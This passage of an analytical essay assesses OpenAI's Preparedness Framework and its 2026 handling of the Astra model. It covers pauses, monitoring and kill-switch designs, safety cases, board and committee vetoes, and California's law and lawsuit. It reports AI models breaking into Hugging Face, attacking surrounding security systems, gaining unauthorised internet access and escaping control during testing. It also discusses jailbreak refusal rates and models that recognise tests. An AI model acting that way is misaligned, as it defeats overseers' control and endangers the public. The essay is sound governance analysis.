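Mowshowitz called this "a rather large retreat on the commitments", although he also wrote that it changed little in practice, since both versions allowed mitigations to make up for dangerous abilities. He had hoped that writing its plan down would make OpenAI see that existing mitigations weren't enough. Instead, OpenAI planned to release High models behind stronger versions of the usual safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring and vetted access. He expected these to delay attackers, but to do little more than that if a model was well above the High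 threshold. The framework requires only security controls for a model rated High in self-improvement, so he concluded that OpenAI would be fine with giving the whole world access to one.

OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and find that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. Mowshowitz saw the logic, but he wanted OpenAI to name the rival and wanted a trusted third party to check the comparison. This was meant to prevent two companies from each claiming that the other had been reckless first.

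Mowshowitz knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate for Critical models, and asked OpenAI to say so if it agreed. He repeated that a pause has to come before a model reaches that level. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one.

### Astra

The second version of the Preparedness Framework was still in force in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on complying with new laws in California and the EU, and said that the framework remained the foundation of its approach. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

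Astra had played no part in that incident. OpenAI warned on 7 August that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity, based on evaluations from the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security controls, and extended monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent, including in training. It didn't mention the rule about halting development. OpenAI also didn't say it had forecast this result, and Astra probably already had the abilities when the warning came.

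Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. After the July incident, the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this type of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The company's largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued. OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, considered this a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models.

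The new monitoring is continuous, which is the kind of mitigation Mowshowitz was willing to count. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI said the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the inference it monitors.

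OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed the Critical rating and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI at first limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

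Astra's safeguards were better than those on OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but far from foolproof. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59%. If attempts were independent and there were no other protections, an attacker who made eight attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other protections, including classifiers that look for abuse and stricter limits on risky accounts.

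OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems when given a very hard task. Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around the July incident and trained Astra with special attention to security restrictions. Mowshowitz's worry about optimising for the test applies here, since a model that had learned to avoid only this kind of failure would also score zero.

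OpenAI had not published a Critical standard beforehand. The framework's second version refers readers to an appendix for the High standards but has no equivalent for Critical, and the company's announcements from 7 August to 1 September don't name a Critical standard either. The September announcement requires the safeguards to cover both attackers misusing the model and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. It applies the same "sufficiently minimize" test that the framework uses for High models.

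OpenAI may have used the new training requirements internally as a Critical standard. The framework requires it to specify a standard but not to publish it, so the company may have complied, though nobody outside can check. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before reaching Critical, but it doesn't seem to have done so. Under the rule Mowshowitz proposed in 2023, OpenAI should have stopped before August, and after that it should at least have isolated Astra and stopped improving it. It tightened the isolation but continued some of the training and then released the model.

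### Safety cases and the promised rewrite

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company paused again from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models.

During that pause, on 28 September, the company published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

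*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the intended process. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers then decide whether the run can go ahead. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run if a new problem undermines the safety case. Teams also have to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, one of the ways Mowshowitz feared tests could fail.

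The guidelines put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue training, which is closer to what Mowshowitz had asked for. In 2023 he asked how much progress on alignment would justify developing a High model further, and wrote that OpenAI couldn't proceed until it knew the answer. But a safety case can rest on isolation and monitoring, so OpenAI still counts mitigations when it decides whether to train.

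OpenAI does not appear to have released the rewritten Preparedness Framework as of early December 2026. In the September guidelines, it said only that it was working on a framework to codify its safety-case practices. In October it dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led the safety-case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the way the company handled the firings left former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, dissent reports from those colleagues would be of little use.

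## Who decides, and who can say no

When projections show model M's successor reaching Critical, the beta framework has the Preparedness team include this in its monthly report, along with any protective measures it proposes. The report goes to the board, to Leadership (the chief executive or someone he designates) and to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel drawn from across the company. If the danger is developing too quickly for the normal process, the team can ask for a fast track, in which the SAG handles the case urgently and its chair works out an immediate response with Leadership.

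The SAG judges the merits of the case, and its chair has the final say within the group. The chair forwards the case to Leadership with draft next steps and reasons, and copies in the board and the Preparedness team. For M's successor, the draft might propose halting training. Leadership makes the decision and oversees whatever follows. The board can ask for more information, reverse the decision or order a different course.

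If the SAG recommends a halt and the chief executive decides to carry on, training continues unless the board steps in. Neither the SAG nor the Preparedness team can hold it up.

OpenAI also promised that independent auditors would check the scorecard by reproducing the results or reviewing the methods. The SAG would call for a safety drill at least once a year, to rehearse responses to fast-moving emergencies and see how they held up under commercial pressure. Mowshowitz thought this was great in principle but "easy to ignore" if the company didn't mean it. The beta gives his suspicion some support, because decisions about audits and drills go through the same chain, which gives leadership the final word on how outsiders check its work unless the board overrules it.

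### The board's override

Mowshowitz called it very good that the board had an explicit power to reverse decisions, since this gave it an option short of firing the chief executive. He noted that, in theory, whoever can overrule a decision is the one making it. He asked how OpenAI would keep the board fully informed and make sure that directors felt able to use the power. He also wanted directors to defer to management enough, but not too much.

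OpenAI provided fairly well for keeping the board informed. Under the beta framework, the board gets the monthly report directly, and OpenAI promises to give it documents without being asked. Directors would struggle to overrule the chief executive on a risk they had learned about only from him.

A document can't easily settle whether the directors would dare to overrule the chief executive. Reversing one decision is a much smaller step than dismissing him, but a chief executive who cannot accept the reversal can threaten to leave. Any director considering an override would remember how the staff reacted when the board dismissed Altman.

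### Four vetoes and a red button

Mowshowitz worried most that the structure treats decisions to proceed and to halt alike. Leadership makes both, and the board can reverse both. He wanted a risky release, or a decision to continue training past a checkpoint, to require approval from the Preparedness team, the SAG, Leadership and the board, so that any one of them could refuse. He would still leave reasonable decisions to Leadership, and people could disagree without using their veto. He also wanted each group to have a "big red button" to halt things instantly in an emergency, until there was time to think. He wanted some members of the SAG to come from outside the company.

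Part of the argument for giving several bodies a veto is that a dangerous release gets through only if all of them miss it. To use invented numbers, if each body would miss 30% of dangerous releases and wrongly block 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent, four bodies with vetoes would let through 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, of dangerous releases. But they would also block 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, of safe ones, compared with 5% for a single decision-maker.

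If one release in a thousand is dangerous, the extra vetoes are worth having when a catastrophe costs more than about 460 times as much as a mistaken delay. Even if a catastrophe cost only $200 billion, near the bottom of OpenAI's definition, the vetoes would still be worth having if the average mistaken delay cost $400 million.

The assumption that the four bodies would judge independently is shaky. All four would rely on the Preparedness team's tests, so if those missed the danger, all four probably would too. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair, under a clause that Mowshowitz didn't discuss in 2023. Outside members would make the SAG's judgement more independent, but mainly if someone other than Leadership picked them.

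Deadlock is usually safe, because if the four can't agree on a new release, OpenAI keeps the models it already has. But delay can be dangerous, for instance when a released model needs an urgent fix. Mowshowitz didn't specify who would decide which steps were risky enough to need four approvals or how a veto would end, and a working rule would need both.

OpenAI had clearly thought about delay, because the beta says Leadership can act without the SAG, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". OpenAI also tells the SAG to recommend measures that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", with a pause as the last resort. Mowshowitz passed over both clauses in his first review, though they strengthen his case by making the SAG an adviser that Leadership can bypass and that has instructions to avoid disruption.

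### The Challenger comparison

Mowshowitz wrote that his arrangement would have prevented the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. He argued that the engineers could advise but had no veto, and that the decision-makers were under political pressure.

The findings of the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, support what Mowshowitz wrote about the engineers. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against flying because the cold might cause rubber seals in the rocket joints to fail. NASA managers challenged them. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The commission concluded that they did so to accommodate a major customer. But it found no outside pressure on NASA's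 decision, so "political" is accurate only if it includes pressure within and between the two organisations.

Before the Challenger launch, a senior NASA manager had said he would not launch against Thiokol's recommendation. The company therefore had something close to a veto, but its managers gave it up when NASA, their customer, pushed back. The engineers themselves would have needed the veto, which is a reason to give one to OpenAI's Preparedness team and not only to the people above it. The NASA officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the engineers' objection. OpenAI's monthly report to the board would make a similar failure less likely.

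### A narrower version

Akash (2023) made a similar proposal in *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* and credited Mowshowitz. Akash wanted to give the chair of the SAG and the head of the Preparedness team vetoes over development and release. This would be simpler to run than four approvals, and it would be obvious who had failed to object.

Akash's other recommendations would have made it harder for Leadership to talk itself into going ahead. Akash wanted OpenAI to give examples of safeguards it would consider sufficient, or say so if it didn't yet know of any. OpenAI should also add levels for general ability, like Anthropic's, and either lower the High threshold for autonomy or explain how it would prevent a runaway intelligence explosion when using such models internally. It should be able to keep its models safe from criminals before it builds a High model, and from governments before it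 builds a Critical one. Akash also wanted drills every month, or perhaps five a year at first.

One reader replied that a veto changes who gets the job. The choice might be between a cautious expert who has to persuade people and a less perceptive one who can veto but never sees a reason to. This objection is serious at OpenAI because the chief executive makes the appointments, and it would be much weaker if the board made them.

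### What the second version guarantees

In the second version, Leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". Mowshowitz summed this up as "It's Sam Altman's call. Full stop." He repeated his request for four vetoes and this time quoted the filibuster clause, noting that it had been in the beta too. He wrote that the board could technically reverse Altman, but that it could also fire him, and its attempt to do so in 2023 had failed. He concluded that the framework commits OpenAI to nothing, because Leadership can decide whatever it wants and rewrite the rules. He credited OpenAI with being open about this.

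OpenAI also weakened several of the beta's checks in the second version of the framework. The appendix on decision-making leaves out the monthly report, the promise to send the board documents unasked and the duty to consult the board about appointments to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI "deprioritized" drills in favour of continuous testing of its safeguards. Outside testing now depends on whether OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. Employees can object by reporting suspected violations, and they can ask for a summary of the SAG's recommendations, but they can't block a decision.

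Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion more formally in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object lets people do or pushes them to do, to classify each clause of the framework's second version by how strongly it acts on the SAG, Leadership or the board. People can work around a clause that allows, encourages or requests something, but not one that demands or refuses it.

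They found requests to evaluate three areas of risk but no demands to evaluate any. The filibuster clause is the only refusal in their tables, and so the firmest rule they identified. It denies the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) any power to block Leadership, meaning the chief executive.

They argue that the framework demands nothing, partly because it is "materially nothing more" than a PDF file, but the same objection would apply to any published policy, including a much stricter one. Their criticisms of individual clauses are more useful because OpenAI could change those clauses.

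Coggins and colleagues also say that Altman co-leads the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these decisions. That was true when the board set up the committee in May 2024, but in September 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman had left it and that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. OpenAI also said that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general let OpenAI restructure on terms that allow the committee to halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

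One of the four vetoes that Mowshowitz wanted therefore exists, at least for releases, and his phrase "Sam Altman's call" slightly overstated Altman's control even when he wrote it. The committee's power is still weaker than the one he proposed, because the committee has to intervene to stop a risky release, whereas he wanted the release to require the board's approval. OpenAI doesn't explicitly promise to publish a reversal, or a SAG recommendation that Leadership rejected, so the board could use its power without anyone outside OpenAI knowing.

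### Who said no in 2026

OpenAI paused training in 2026. In September it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It is unclear who made that decision or who ordered the pauses. If Altman did, they show that he was willing to stop, which is good news but doesn't resolve Mowshowitz's concern. He wanted somebody else to be able to stop OpenAI when its chief executive wasn't willing.

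OpenAI's emergency stop has come closer to what Mowshowitz asked for. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model is producing output. The system can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the output also stops if the system goes down. Under the monitoring rules for Astra, people well below Leadership can stop a running job, at least when an alarm has gone off. The button Mowshowitz proposed would also have let someone who was worried stop a job when no alarm had gone off.

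The Preparedness team, which would have held the first of his vetoes, may no longer exist as a single team. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in other teams (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

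The two accounts agree that different people are responsible for different risks, but differ on whether those people still form a team. For a veto, whether they are called a team matters less than whether anyone below Jain looks at all the risks together and can report directly to the board. The framework's second version wouldn't prevent OpenAI from splitting up the team, because its appendix on decision-making gives the team no role.

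### Whether the law makes the promises binding

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May for this purpose, and it also covers the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower bar than the Preparedness Framework's. It rules out releasing a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels.

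It changes little about who decides what is acceptable. For details of how it governs releases, OpenAI refers readers to the same appendix of the Preparedness Framework that gives Leadership the final decision. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees risk for EU purposes, but OpenAI doesn't say whether that board could block a release. OpenAI can still revise the document, but it has to show material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board, and publish them with its reasons within 30 days.

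The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, says OpenAI has already broken the California law at least three times. In May the company described three tiers of risk in areas including cyberattacks and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that it then assigned no tiers to its next major models, including Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. The company had promised to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", which gives it some discretion.

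California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is unlikely to worry OpenAI much. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. But even strict enforcement would only hold OpenAI to the procedure it wrote. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". If a rule gives the chief executive the final say, the company complies with that rule whatever he decides.

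Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that it misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on how many violations he can prove. He has also asked for court orders to end the practices, and OpenAI's leadership couldn't revise those orders.
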